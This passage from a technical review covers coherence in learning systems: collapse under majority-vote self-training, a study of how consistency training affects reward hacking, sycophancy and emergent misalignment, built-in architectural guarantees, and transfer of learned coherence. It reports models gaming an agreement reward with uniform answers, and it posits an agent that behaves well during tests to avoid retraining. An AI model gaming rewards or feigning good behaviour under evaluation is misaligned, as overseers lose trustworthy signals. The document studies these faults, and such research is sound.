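Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose this factor is 2, and the majority answer is wrong and starts with a probability of 0.40, while the correct answer starts with 0.35. After three rounds, their probabilities are 0.84 and 0.09. Real training moves the probabilities only part of this distance in each round.

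An early lead is hard to reverse. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, counted a question as settled once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In runs they continued for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the leader on any of 1,792 settled questions.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight model on 17,398 math problems, with 32 attempts at each. Its accuracy on separate contest problems roughly doubled by 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed while the reward for agreement jumped. The model had learned to write essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This maximizes the reward, since identical answers always agree. To prevent such a collapse, He and colleagues tried many settings, but even the most stable only delayed it to about 1,000 steps.

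*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) tests this training on 128 math problems, chosen so that a small model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. After 200 steps, the model gave the same answer in at least 95% of attempts on 66% to 79% of the problems that had been undecided at the start. The accuracy of a single attempt rose from 35.4% to 48.1%. But when a separate grading model chose the best of 32 attempts, accuracy fell from 60.3% before training to 52.6% after, probably because the correct minority answers it could have chosen had disappeared.

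A bonus for rare answers kept more of them, and at least one of 32 attempts was correct on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without the bonus. However, Hwang and Hwang prove, for a model of a single question, that a bonus that treats all answers alike can't change which answer is most common. In another of their tests, a model answered 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each and settled on the same letter for most of them. If the correct letters are evenly spread, a model that always gives the same letter is right on 10% of questions, no better than guessing.

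*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why different questions end up with the same answer. Some changes to a network affect one question, while others push the answers to all questions in the same direction. With N questions, each receives 1/N of the training, so its answer takes N times as long to settle. Training on every question strengthens a shared bias, so the bias grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. With enough questions, the bias dominates before the individual answers settle. The reward then approaches its maximum, while accuracy falls to the share of questions for which the common answer is right. This would explain a result that Ding cites from He and colleagues, in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently failed with 512 or more.

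Wrong votes often do less harm than this suggests. Wilson (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that training on majority votes changed the weights of five models in almost the same direction as training on correct answers. At practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and errors on different questions largely cancel. This is consistent with Ding's collapse, which occurs when the errors point in the same direction and so cannot cancel. In Wilson's experiments, models trained on correct answers still performed better in the end.

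### Consistency training on models with known faults

Wrong answers are not the only thing that consistency training might reinforce. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested its effect on misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what a model's developers or users want. They started with seven language models of 7 to 70 billion weights and trained 108 copies, each to misbehave in one of four ways:

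- Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that works only on the listed tests.
- Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that follows narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice.
- Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.
- A spurious correlation is a misleading shortcut, such as rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.

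They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In five of them, the model writes answers to new prompts and is trained on a processed version of those answers. Self-confidence keeps whichever of three answers the model assigns the highest probability. Diverse decoding generates three answers by different procedures, and a separate model picks one. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. Self-refinement has the model revise a draft, and self-rewarding attaches the model's own score to its answer.

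The remaining methods pair a plain prompt with one that makes the fault more likely, for example by including a user's wrong answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same output to both prompts, while activation consistency training (ACT) trains it to match its internal activity across the two prompts. The table shows how often each method made the fault less common.

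| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 41% | 50% | 33% | 15% |
| Diverse decoding | 74% | 43% | 64% | 42% |
| Multi-view | 41% | 76% | 37% | 22% |
| Self-refinement | 74% | 78% | 52% | 22% |
| Self-rewarding | 37% | 70% | 63% | 26% |
| BCT | 95% | 95% | 70% | 35% |
| ACT | 100% | 95% | 30% | 10% |
| All runs | 63% | 72% | 50% | 25% |

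Africa and Mani report that four of the seven methods usually reduced reward hacking and five usually reduced emergent misalignment, but all seven increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. Only six of the 28 combinations were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In those six, ACT and BCT each reduced both reward hacking and emergent misalignment, and ACT and self-confidence each increased sycophancy.

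ACT and BCT also reduced reward hacking the most, by an average of 55 and 49 percentage points. But the models trained with them averaged only 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, while those trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from damage to the models' general abilities.

### Why some faults grow and others shrink

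Africa and Mani prove that keeping the highest-scoring of several answers can make a particular fault more or less likely, depending on how the fault varies with the score. For a given prompt, let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If η never falls as the score rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to show the fault as a randomly chosen one, and drawing more candidates never lowers that probability. If η never rises with the score, selection has the opposite effect. This is because the highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score.

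Suppose half of all answers get a high score, and the fault appears in 40% of high-scoring answers and 20% of low-scoring ones. A random answer then shows the fault 30% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of three candidates gives a high-scoring answer 7/8 of the time, so the selected answer shows the fault 7/8 × 40% + 1/8 × 20% = 37.5% of the time. If the two fault rates were reversed, selection would lower the rate to 22.5%.

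However, selection seems to explain little of the experimental results. Fault rates usually differed by less than 10 percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers. Africa and Mani also trained models on a single answer per prompt, without selection. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as the consistency methods did. They conclude that retraining on the model's own outputs, rather than choosing among them, causes much of the effect.

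Sycophancy may be different. It fell by an average of 0.7 points in the runs without selection but rose by 4.1 points under the five methods that select or otherwise process answers. This suggests the processing matters, but in direct comparisons, only multi-view consistency was significantly worse than the runs without selection.

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training reinforces stable faults and reduces unstable ones. A sycophantic model can use the same template of praise and agreement in every answer, while reward hacking takes many forms. The two faults were about equally common before consistency training, at 78% and 76%, so stability can't simply mean frequency. As evidence, they compared how models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights answered the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect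 because it compares two models rather than one model's answers under different conditions.

In the largest models, which have 70 billion weights, reward hacking did not fall in any of the ten runs and rose by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack rewards in a more coherent way, which makes the fault stable. This suggestion fits their explanation, but they made it after seeing the results, and they ran each combination only once at this size.

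### Adding an outside standard

One remedy is to correct stable faults before consistency training begins. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in a version of Llama without instruction training, but barely changed in an instruction-trained version. Africa and Mani note that earlier researchers successfully used ACT and BCT against sycophancy in models that usually weren't sycophantic on the plain prompt. These methods train a model to copy whatever it does on the plain prompt, so they help only if that behavior is good.

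Another remedy is to combine consistency with an outside standard of truth, as Dragonevskiy's anchor does. Shafayat and colleagues found that in majority-vote training, known answers to 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop before accuracy collapsed. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that carefully choosing which problems get true answers substantially reduces collapse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives more weight to votes that a tool has verified. He and colleagues favor outside checks such as compilers and proof checkers because these stay equally reliable as the model improves.

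A compiler can't check whether advice is kind or a policy is fair, so developers often use a reward model trained on human preferences. When Africa and Mani had an independent reward model choose the answers to train on, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. An outside standard therefore has to penalize the particular fault, not just be independent of the model being trained.

Africa and Mani also recommend testing for misalignment after consistency training, since success on one fault doesn't rule out harm elsewhere. Scores on StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests, rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. (One passage in their appendix treats this rise as an improvement, but a higher score means more compliance.)

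### Whether a more coherent agent is safer

Coherence is useful because it makes an agent predictable. An auditor who has worked out a coherent agent's preferences can predict choices that nobody has tested. An incoherent agent might refuse a dangerous request in one wording and help with it in another. Pres and colleagues suggest that models that are easier to explain may also be easier to control.

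The case against coherence is that it also makes an agent more effective at pursuing a bad goal. Suppose a harmful plan takes 20 steps, and at each step the agent has a 10% chance of switching to a different goal. It completes the plan 12% of the time. If the chance of switching falls to 1%, it completes the plan 82% of the time. The same calculation applies to useful plans, so whether more coherence helps or harms depends on the agent's goal.

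Coherence can also hide a bad goal. A tester who doesn't know the right answer can still find faults by looking for contradictions, but a model that is wrong in the same way every time doesn't contradict itself. The argument from predictability assumes that the auditor knows which outcomes matter to the agent. An agent whose goal is to avoid retraining could coherently behave well during tests and badly afterwards.

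So coherence seems desirable in an agent whose goals people have good reason to trust, but risky as a substitute for checking those goals. Africa and Mani did not test models that deceive their developers in pursuit of a hidden goal, but they expect such deception to be a coherent fault. If so, their explanation implies that consistency training would tend to reinforce it.

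## Coherence guaranteed by architecture compared with coherence learned from data

Consistency training can make contradictions rarer, but it can't rule them out on questions that the training didn't cover. A network's architecture can sometimes rule them out by construction. A condition holds by construction if the network meets it on every input, whatever its weights, so it holds even before training and bad training can't break it.

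### Designs that cannot break a rule

A network that ranks options by a single score can't have circular preferences, even if its weights are random and its choices are silly.

A similar design would remove the incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar found in forecasts of 14 events built from four ranges of a stock's return. Suppose a network outputs only four numbers, z₁ to z₄, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

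pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The results are always positive and add up to 1. A program can then calculate the probability of each event by adding up the probabilities of the ranges it contains, so the arbitrage profit is zero for any weights. Companies do something similar in hierarchical forecasting when they forecast sales for each shop and add up the forecasts to get a regional total. But the errors can add up too. If the forecasts for 100 shops are each 2 units too high, the regional forecast is 200 units too high, and a separate forecast of the total might have been closer.

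This design needs one output for every joint outcome, so it becomes impractical when there are many unrelated questions. Left-to-right language models such as GPT-2 avoid the problem by applying softmax to one token at a time, which still gives a single joint distribution over texts.

Other designs guarantee an inequality. The cheapest route from A to C can't cost more than the cheapest route from A to B plus the cheapest from B to C. A quasimetric is a measure of distance that obeys this triangle inequality but may depend on the direction of travel. A simple quasimetric network gives each place x several numbers fᵢ(x) and calculates

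d(x, y) = Σᵢ max(0, fᵢ(y) − fᵢ(x))

If the numbers are (0, 2) for a valley and (6, 0) for a summit, the distance is 6 going up and 2 going down. Stopping at a hut can't shorten either distance, whatever numbers the network assigns to the hut, because the increase in any number over the whole trip can't exceed the sum of its increases over the two stages.

Equivariant networks guarantee a symmetry. If g is a transformation, such as a rotation, then

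f(g·x) = g·f(x)

A network's architecture can guarantee that if someone rotates a molecule, the predicted forces on its atoms rotate with it. Many networks that predict these forces also guarantee conservation of energy, by predicting one energy for each arrangement of atoms and calculating the forces from the slope of that energy. The energy works like a utility function. Moving the atoms around a closed loop can't produce a net gain or loss of energy, just as an agent with a utility function can't lose money by going around a cycle of trades it prefers. A network that predicts the forces directly doesn't guarantee conservation of energy.

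Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 of these networks against rules that the exact physics must obey. A deviation of d from a rule scores exp(−d/λ), where λ sets how strict the test is. Families of networks with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98, while three families that had to learn the symmetry scored near zero. But the test is very strict, since with λ at 0.001 a deviation of 0.005 scores less than 0.01.

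ORB-v3, one of the networks, comes in two versions that share most of their design. The version that calculates forces from an energy scored 0.82 for agreement between forces and energy, compared with 0.21 for the version that predicts forces directly. The score of 0.82 is probably below 1 because rounding in the computer's arithmetic makes a mathematically exact guarantee only approximate.

### What the guarantees leave out

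A guarantee covers only the condition that engineers built in. Some of the networks guarantee symmetry under rotation but not reflection. One of them, DPA-4-Pro, scored 0.994 for rotation and 0.035 for reflection.

The guarantee against circular preferences requires an option's score to stay the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose the professor's contracts A, B and C, which pay $5,000, $5,500 and $6,000, get 3, 2 and 1 points for prestige. A network that adjusts its scores to the options on offer could score each contract as its prestige points plus w times its salary in thousands of dollars, where w is 1 if the salaries on offer differ by $500 and 3 if they differ by $1,000.

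| Contracts on offer | w | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | A 8, B 7.5 | A |
| B and C | 1 | B 7.5, C 7 | B |
| A and C | 3 | A 18, C 19 | C |

The network picks the highest score every time, but its preferences are circular and the dean can collect the $60 again.

Scores can also depend on wording. Suppose a network gives a score of 8 to a formal description of contract A, 7 to a description of contract B, and 6 to a casual description of A. Its ranking of the three texts is transitive. But an agent that trades on these scores and holds A under the casual description will pay to swap it for B, then pay to swap B for A under the formal description, leaving it with the original contract and less money.

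The guarantee for language models has the same limit, because it applies to texts and not to the events they describe. When asked for the probability of rain, a model might assign a probability of 0.9 to the answer "0.6" and 0.1 to the answer "0.7". When asked for the probability of no rain, it might assign 0.8 to "0.5" and 0.2 to "0.4". The architecture guarantees that the probabilities of the possible answers to each question add up to 1. But the most likely answers to the two questions, 0.6 and 0.5, add up to 1.1 instead of 1.

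A guarantee of coherence also doesn't make a network's answers accurate. A quasimetric network can assign every trip a distance of zero without violating the triangle inequality. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, prove a less obvious result about networks that predict forces between atoms. Scientists use these networks to simulate how often atoms take up each arrangement. Ananth and Yue construct a network whose average error shrinks exponentially as the number of atoms grows, but whose simulations spend almost all their time in the wrong arrangements. Its errors are confined to arrangements that are too rare in reality to affect the average much, but so numerous that the simulation can end up among them. Under certain assumptions, something similar can happen even when the network has built-in symmetry and derives all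 its forces from a single energy function. These are worst cases and don't show that any existing network fails this way.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

A middle course is to leave the network's answers unconstrained and then project them onto the nearest coherent ones. A theorem about proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, supports this. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that, under any continuous proper rule that adds up scores for separate events, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better whatever happens. No forecast scores better than a coherent one in every outcome. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*,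 replaces continuity with a weaker condition.

For the Brier score, the projection is one of these better forecasts. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 to two events, although the first can't happen without the second. The events could be heavy rain and rain. In the nearest coherent forecast, both probabilities are 0.75. The table shows the sum of the two squared errors, which is twice the Brier score.

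| Outcome | Original forecast | After projection | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.080 |
| Light rain | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.480 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.080 |

The score always improves because the original forecast, its projection and the actual outcome form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the projection. If the angle were smaller, a small step from the projection toward the outcome would lead to a point nearer the original forecast. That point would also be coherent, because the coherent set is convex, so the projection would not be the nearest coherent forecast. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total squared error therefore falls by at least the squared distance between the forecast and its projection, which here is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

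The projection is guaranteed to improve only the total. If the day stays dry, the projection makes the rain forecast worse by raising it from 0.55 to 0.75.

If a network's last step projects its answers onto the set of coherent answers, the answers within each group are coherent by construction. But the projection requires all the answers in the group at once, and a specification of how the events are related. It also takes a lot of computation when there are many events, because the coherent set can have a corner for every joint outcome.

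Enforcing only some of the conditions, such as those within pairs, takes less computation. Dragonevskiy proves that this still improves the Brier score in every outcome if it changes the forecast, because the argument about angles works for any convex set that contains all the possible outcomes. But it leaves some incoherent forecasts unchanged. The forecaster who is certain that exactly one event in each pair of three events will happen already meets every pairwise condition, so the contradiction remains. Projection onto the full coherent set would lower each of the three probabilities from 1 to 2/3.

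Averaging can also make a network respect a symmetry exactly. For reflection, a program can run the network on an arrangement of atoms and on its mirror image, reflect the second answer back, and average the two. Hänseroth and Dreßler point out that this doubles the computation. The method also works for the forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5. The second answer implies 0.5 for rain, and averaging that with 0.6 gives 0.55, the same result as projection.

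### Whether built-in structure still helps at scale

Building structure into a network takes engineering work and can slow the network down, so it has to work better than using more data or computation. Pres and colleagues observe that developers used to shape a model's behavior largely through its architecture, but now design architectures mainly for scale and shape behavior through data.

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with one that had built-in symmetry under rotation, translation and reflection. Both were trained to predict how solid objects move and collide. The ordinary transformer did much worse when data were scarce. Training it on randomly transformed copies of the examples (data augmentation) closed this gap, at least when training went through the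 data thousands of times.

With practically unlimited data, the symmetric network's error was about half the ordinary network's at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. According to the fitted curves, the ordinary network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. The practical advantage may be much smaller, because training times for the same nominal number of operations differed by up to a factor of ten. Both networks' errors fell at similar rates as computation increased. If extrapolated, the curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether the advantage would disappear.

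Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in rotational symmetry grows with scale. They trained four types of network to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. With ten times the computation, the error fell by about 28% for the network without built-in symmetry and by about 60% for the one with the most detailed symmetric features. These networks also differ in other ways, but within a single type of network, more detailed symmetric features also made the error fall faster as computation increased.

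In the same study, adding a loss term for symmetry to the ordinary network's training did not make its error fall faster as computation increased, and each training example took six times as much computation. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025), a paper on image recognition, also reports that neither data augmentation nor a penalty reliably made networks respond consistently when objects changed size.

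Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, are more optimistic about learning symmetry from data. Their design, PET, has no built-in rotational symmetry, but a version with 730 million weights matched the best symmetric networks at identifying stable materials. A smaller version had the lowest energy errors on all seven groups of molecules tested and the lowest force errors on five. PET needed more passes through the data, but each pass took less computation, which largely made up for this. Yet both PET networks in Hänseroth and Dreßler's test scored 0.000 for rotation, so a network can violate a symmetry slightly and still be among the most accurate.

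These results conflict less if some symmetries are easier to learn than others. Bigi and colleagues estimate how hard a symmetry is to learn by counting how many copies of each example a network would need. It would need only one extra copy for reflection and about 20,000 for rotation, which is still feasible, especially since large datasets already contain similar structures in many orientations. But the order in which a program lists the atoms shouldn't matter either, and 30 neighboring atoms can be listed in about 2.7 × 10³² orders. PET therefore builds in this symmetry, as do both of Brehmer's transformers.

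By this measure, logical coherence looks hard to learn from examples alone, because the number of ways to combine claims grows at least exponentially with the number of claims. It is also hard to build into the architecture, because engineers know exactly how a rotation changes a molecule but nobody has an equally exact rule for when two texts express the same question.

Built-in structure can also make a network worse at the kind of problem it was trained on. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) compares two amortized samplers, one of which has built-in symmetry under changes of scale. The symmetric sampler generalized better but did somewhat worse on the family of problems it had trained on, probably because the other sampler could learn the typical scale of those problems.

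Structure can be added partway through training. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, 2024) recommends first training a network to predict forces directly, which is faster, and then training it further with forces calculated from an energy.

### Forcing preferences into one score

An architectural guarantee can do harm if the condition it enforces doesn't fit what the network has to learn. A single score for each option can't represent the circular majorities of a divided group, and it can also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of people prefer dish A to dish B by 1 unit of utility, while the other 40% are allergic to A and prefer B by 10 units. B is better by 3.4 units on average, but a Bradley–Terry model trained on their choices gives A the higher score because A wins 60% of the comparisons. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language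 World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a general proof that if preferences depend on something the model can't observe, and training draws pairs of options uniformly, the model's scores rank options by how often they win, not by their average utility.

Shi and colleagues show that single scores can also distort probabilities, even when the judge is always truthful. In their experiment, the judge picks whichever of two possible outcomes is closer to what happened. They then train the model using its probability for each outcome as that outcome's Bradley–Terry score.

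Suppose, for example, that a ball rolls left half the time and right half the time, but never stops in the middle. When the judge compares left with middle, left wins if the ball went left, and middle wins if it went right, because middle is closer to where the ball ended up. Each wins half the time, and the same is true of the other two pairs. The best Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives all three outcomes a probability of 1/3, even though the ball never stops in the middle.

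The comparisons contain enough information to avoid this mistake. Left beats middle half the time, and only when the ball goes left, so the ball goes left half the time. By the same reasoning, it goes right half the time, which leaves no probability for the middle. But this inference requires knowing the judge's rule, which the Bradley–Terry formula does not use.

The experiment used a language model to predict which of 12 outcomes would follow a simulated robot's push. The model was accurate at first, but Bradley–Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions. When Shi and colleagues trained the model on the same comparisons with a formula that included the judge's rule, at most 1.4 points ended up on such outcomes. The study covers only one task, one model and one judge, but the shift comes from the Bradley–Terry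 formula, so a larger model trained with it would have the same optimum.

The distortion also affected decisions, because the model rejected a push if its probability of a hazard exceeded a fixed threshold. After Bradley–Terry training, it wrongly rejected pushes in about 13% of cases, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold removed the resulting loss, but choosing it required the true probabilities, which the comparisons were supposed to replace.

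## Whether learned coherence survives unfamiliar situations

A network with a built-in coherence condition meets it on every input, but a network that learned to be coherent may stop being coherent when the task, the world or the goal changes. Suppose a network has learned from English weather records to tell a farmer when to cut hay, which needs dry days. The task changes if the farmer asks when to paint the barn. The world changes if the farmer moves to Florida, where the same morning clouds lead to different afternoons. The goal changes if the farmer switches from hay to rice and wants rain.

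The network should reuse its probabilities of rain for the barn, but it needs new ones in Florida. For the rice, it should keep the original probabilities but rank the outcomes differently.

### New tasks

The effects of Dragonevskiy's betting penalty carried over to new statements, and those of the training in *Self-CTRL* carried over to ten new coins, but both tests were close to the training data. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested transfer further from the training data in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In their main task, a language model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and is then told which one the user chose. The user has fixed preferences that the model never sees. There are only 624 possible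 sets of preferences, so a program can calculate the exact Bayesian answer by starting with all 624 equally likely and ruling out those that contradict the user's choices.

Qiu and colleagues trained three small models to imitate this program's recommendations, including its many wrong guesses in early rounds. They trained other copies of the models on the user's actual choices. The table shows accuracy after five rounds. The models had no training on hotels or web shopping.

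| Model | Trained on | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | nothing further | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | user's choices | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian program | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | nothing further | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | user's choices | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian program | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | nothing further | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | user's choices | 53% | 48% | 66% |
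| | Bayesian program | 68% | 59% | 69% |

The exact program scored 81% on flights. Models learned more from training on its educated guesses than on the correct answers, perhaps because the early rounds didn't provide enough evidence to infer the correct answer.

Training Gemma to copy the program added 39 points on flights, 29 on hotels and 19 on web shopping, which uses real product descriptions. The benefit shrank as the tasks became less like the training task, but much of it remained. Qwen gained more on shopping than on hotels, but training it on users' choices helped almost as much on shopping as training it to copy the program.

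Better recommendations don't prove that a model has become more coherent. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, mainly in the Gemma models. The model trained to copy the program agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on users' choices. If a user's preferences are fixed, the order of their past choices shouldn't matter, and shuffling the earlier rounds didn't significantly change either model's rate of agreement, though individual recommendations may have changed without affecting the average. When the model trained to copy the program disagreed with it, that model gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the program's last choice 17%, so its mistakes were mostly small.

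Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated the models' beliefs about the user from their internal activity, then fed those beliefs into the exact program's decision rule. The model that had copied the program chose about as well as its beliefs allowed. The other model's beliefs contained information that its recommendations did not use. These tests covered only flights, so they don't show whether coherence carried over to hotels and shopping, as accuracy did.

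### Acting on stated probabilities

A model is also incoherent if it states one probability and acts on another. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. It could usually identify the distribution a prompt described, but it couldn't sample from it.

No single flip is right or wrong, so Arabi and colleagues had the model answer each prompt 64 times and scored each answer by comparing it with the others:

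score = 2 × (target probability of this outcome − its frequency in the other 63 answers)

Suppose the target for heads is 0.2 and the model outputs heads 40 times out of 64. Each heads answer scores 2 × (0.2 − 39/63), or about −0.84, and each tails answer scores 2 × (0.8 − 23/63), or about +0.87. Training therefore makes tails more common, and the scores move toward zero as the frequencies approach the target.

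The training used five families of distributions, such as biased coins and the number of heads in several flips. Apart from one family with many rare outcomes, training removed 79% of the error on the training distributions and 67% on distributions from the same families with new parameters. On five new families, it removed 36%. Training directly on the target probabilities fitted the training distributions better but removed about 31% of the error on the new families. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58% to 48%, while the first method left it almost unchanged.

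In a separate experiment, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on draws from urns and on national opinion surveys, then tested it on the book preferences of demographic groups, which it had not seen in training. The training removed between 61% and 72% of the error on this test and lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points. However, the test had the same form as the training tasks, since in all three the model is given a distribution over at most six options and has to make one draw.

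### Small changes to easy questions

These experiments show that training can carry over to new tasks on average. Coherence requires more than a good average, because one wrong answer among several related ones can create a contradiction. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 18 recent models answer every question in a related group correctly. The test has 136 groups of four easy questions, such as counting mugs in a picture. The questions within a group differ only in details like names, order or layout. A model passes a group if it gets all 16 answers right, four for each question.

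The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but passed only 86% of the groups on average. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on groups. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 6.6 points lower on single tries, at 91.2%, but passed 63.0% of the groups.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only 61% of the groups. The best models do much better because their errors cluster on particular questions, though not much by group. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of questions correctly four times out of four. If success on each question were independent of success on the others in its group, the model would pass 77.4% (0.938⁴) of the groups, and it actually passed 80.5%. When the better models failed a group, they usually failed just one of its four questions. A model that lacked the skill would tend to fail all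 four, so the better models seem to have the skill but not to apply it to every version.

The test is a harsh measure of coherence. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier panel had failed it, so ordinary questions should cause fewer failures. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, which is a different fault from reasoning inconsistently. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly, though nobody tested them on the variants.

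Some errors look like stored answers applied to the wrong question. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

More written reasoning made the models more reliable, but mainly on text questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, the share of groups it passed rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. At least for the text questions, the consistency came largely from computation at decision time rather than from the weights alone.

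### A changed world

An amortized posterior can lose its coherence as well as its accuracy when the data differ from the simulations the network was trained on. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) explains this by comparing the network with MCMC. An MCMC sampler that runs long enough returns the posterior that Bayes's rule implies for the assumed model, even if that model describes reality badly. The network may instead return probabilities that don't correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

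*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a problem that has an exact solution. Ten hidden numbers each come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network receives them with added noise of variance 1. If all ten observed numbers are 2, the correct posterior for each hidden number has mean 1 and variance 0.5. A standard network trained on 1,024 simulations failed completely on observations near this point, giving a posterior with almost no spread around wrong values. Such observations aren't extreme, since about 3% of simulated ones lie at least as far from the center.

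This kind of failure is easy to miss because the answer looks like any other. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a network that confidently underestimates the peak storm surge from a Category 5 hurricane. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) trains the network to summarize simulations in a structured way that makes unusual real data stand out. Like the distance check in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, this method flags unfamiliar data.

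Mishra and colleagues instead repair the network with real data, using the rule that the prior times the likelihood, divided by the correct posterior, is the same for every cause. In the army puzzle, the prior times the likelihood is 0.245 if the captain defected and 0.045 if not. Dividing these by the correct posterior probabilities, 0.845 and 0.155, gives 0.29 in both cases. If a network outputs 0.7 and 0.3, the ratios are 0.35 and 0.15, and this difference shows that the network is wrong even if no one knows whether the captain defected.

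Adding a penalty for this variation made the network almost exact on the ten-number problem, even on observations far from both the simulations and the extra data. As few as four unlabeled observations clearly helped. In a test on air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States, the standard network was highly inaccurate for many countries. After training with the penalty on data from eight of the 15 countries, it agreed closely with the reference method for 14 of them.

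The self-consistency penalty is less reliable when a second network has to learn the likelihood. Mishra and colleagues point out that the two networks can then satisfy the condition even when their estimates are wrong. For example, the estimated posterior could equal the prior while the estimated likelihood of the evidence is the same for every cause. The ratio is then constant, but the networks have learned nothing from the data. In *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found that the penalty consistently improved estimates when the likelihood was known, but the benefits were smaller and inconsistent when it had to be learned.

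The data a network encounters may also keep changing. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* shows that applying the penalty to each new dataset in turn can make a network forget how to handle earlier ones. One remedy keeps a small sample of old data and trains on it alongside the new. Another penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier datasets. Both substantially reduced forgetting, but they add computation to training, so the network has to be used more times before amortization saves computation overall.

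Approximate inference can work better than exact inference when conditions change. Qiu and colleagues also tested their flight assistants on real people, who sometimes chose flights that conflicted with their stated preferences. The trained language models did better than the exact Bayesian program on this test. This is probably because the program permanently rules out a set of preferences after one conflicting choice, so it can eliminate the right answer when someone chooses carelessly. The language models had only learned to approximate this rule, which made them less sensitive to such mistakes.

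### Go programs and unusual opponents

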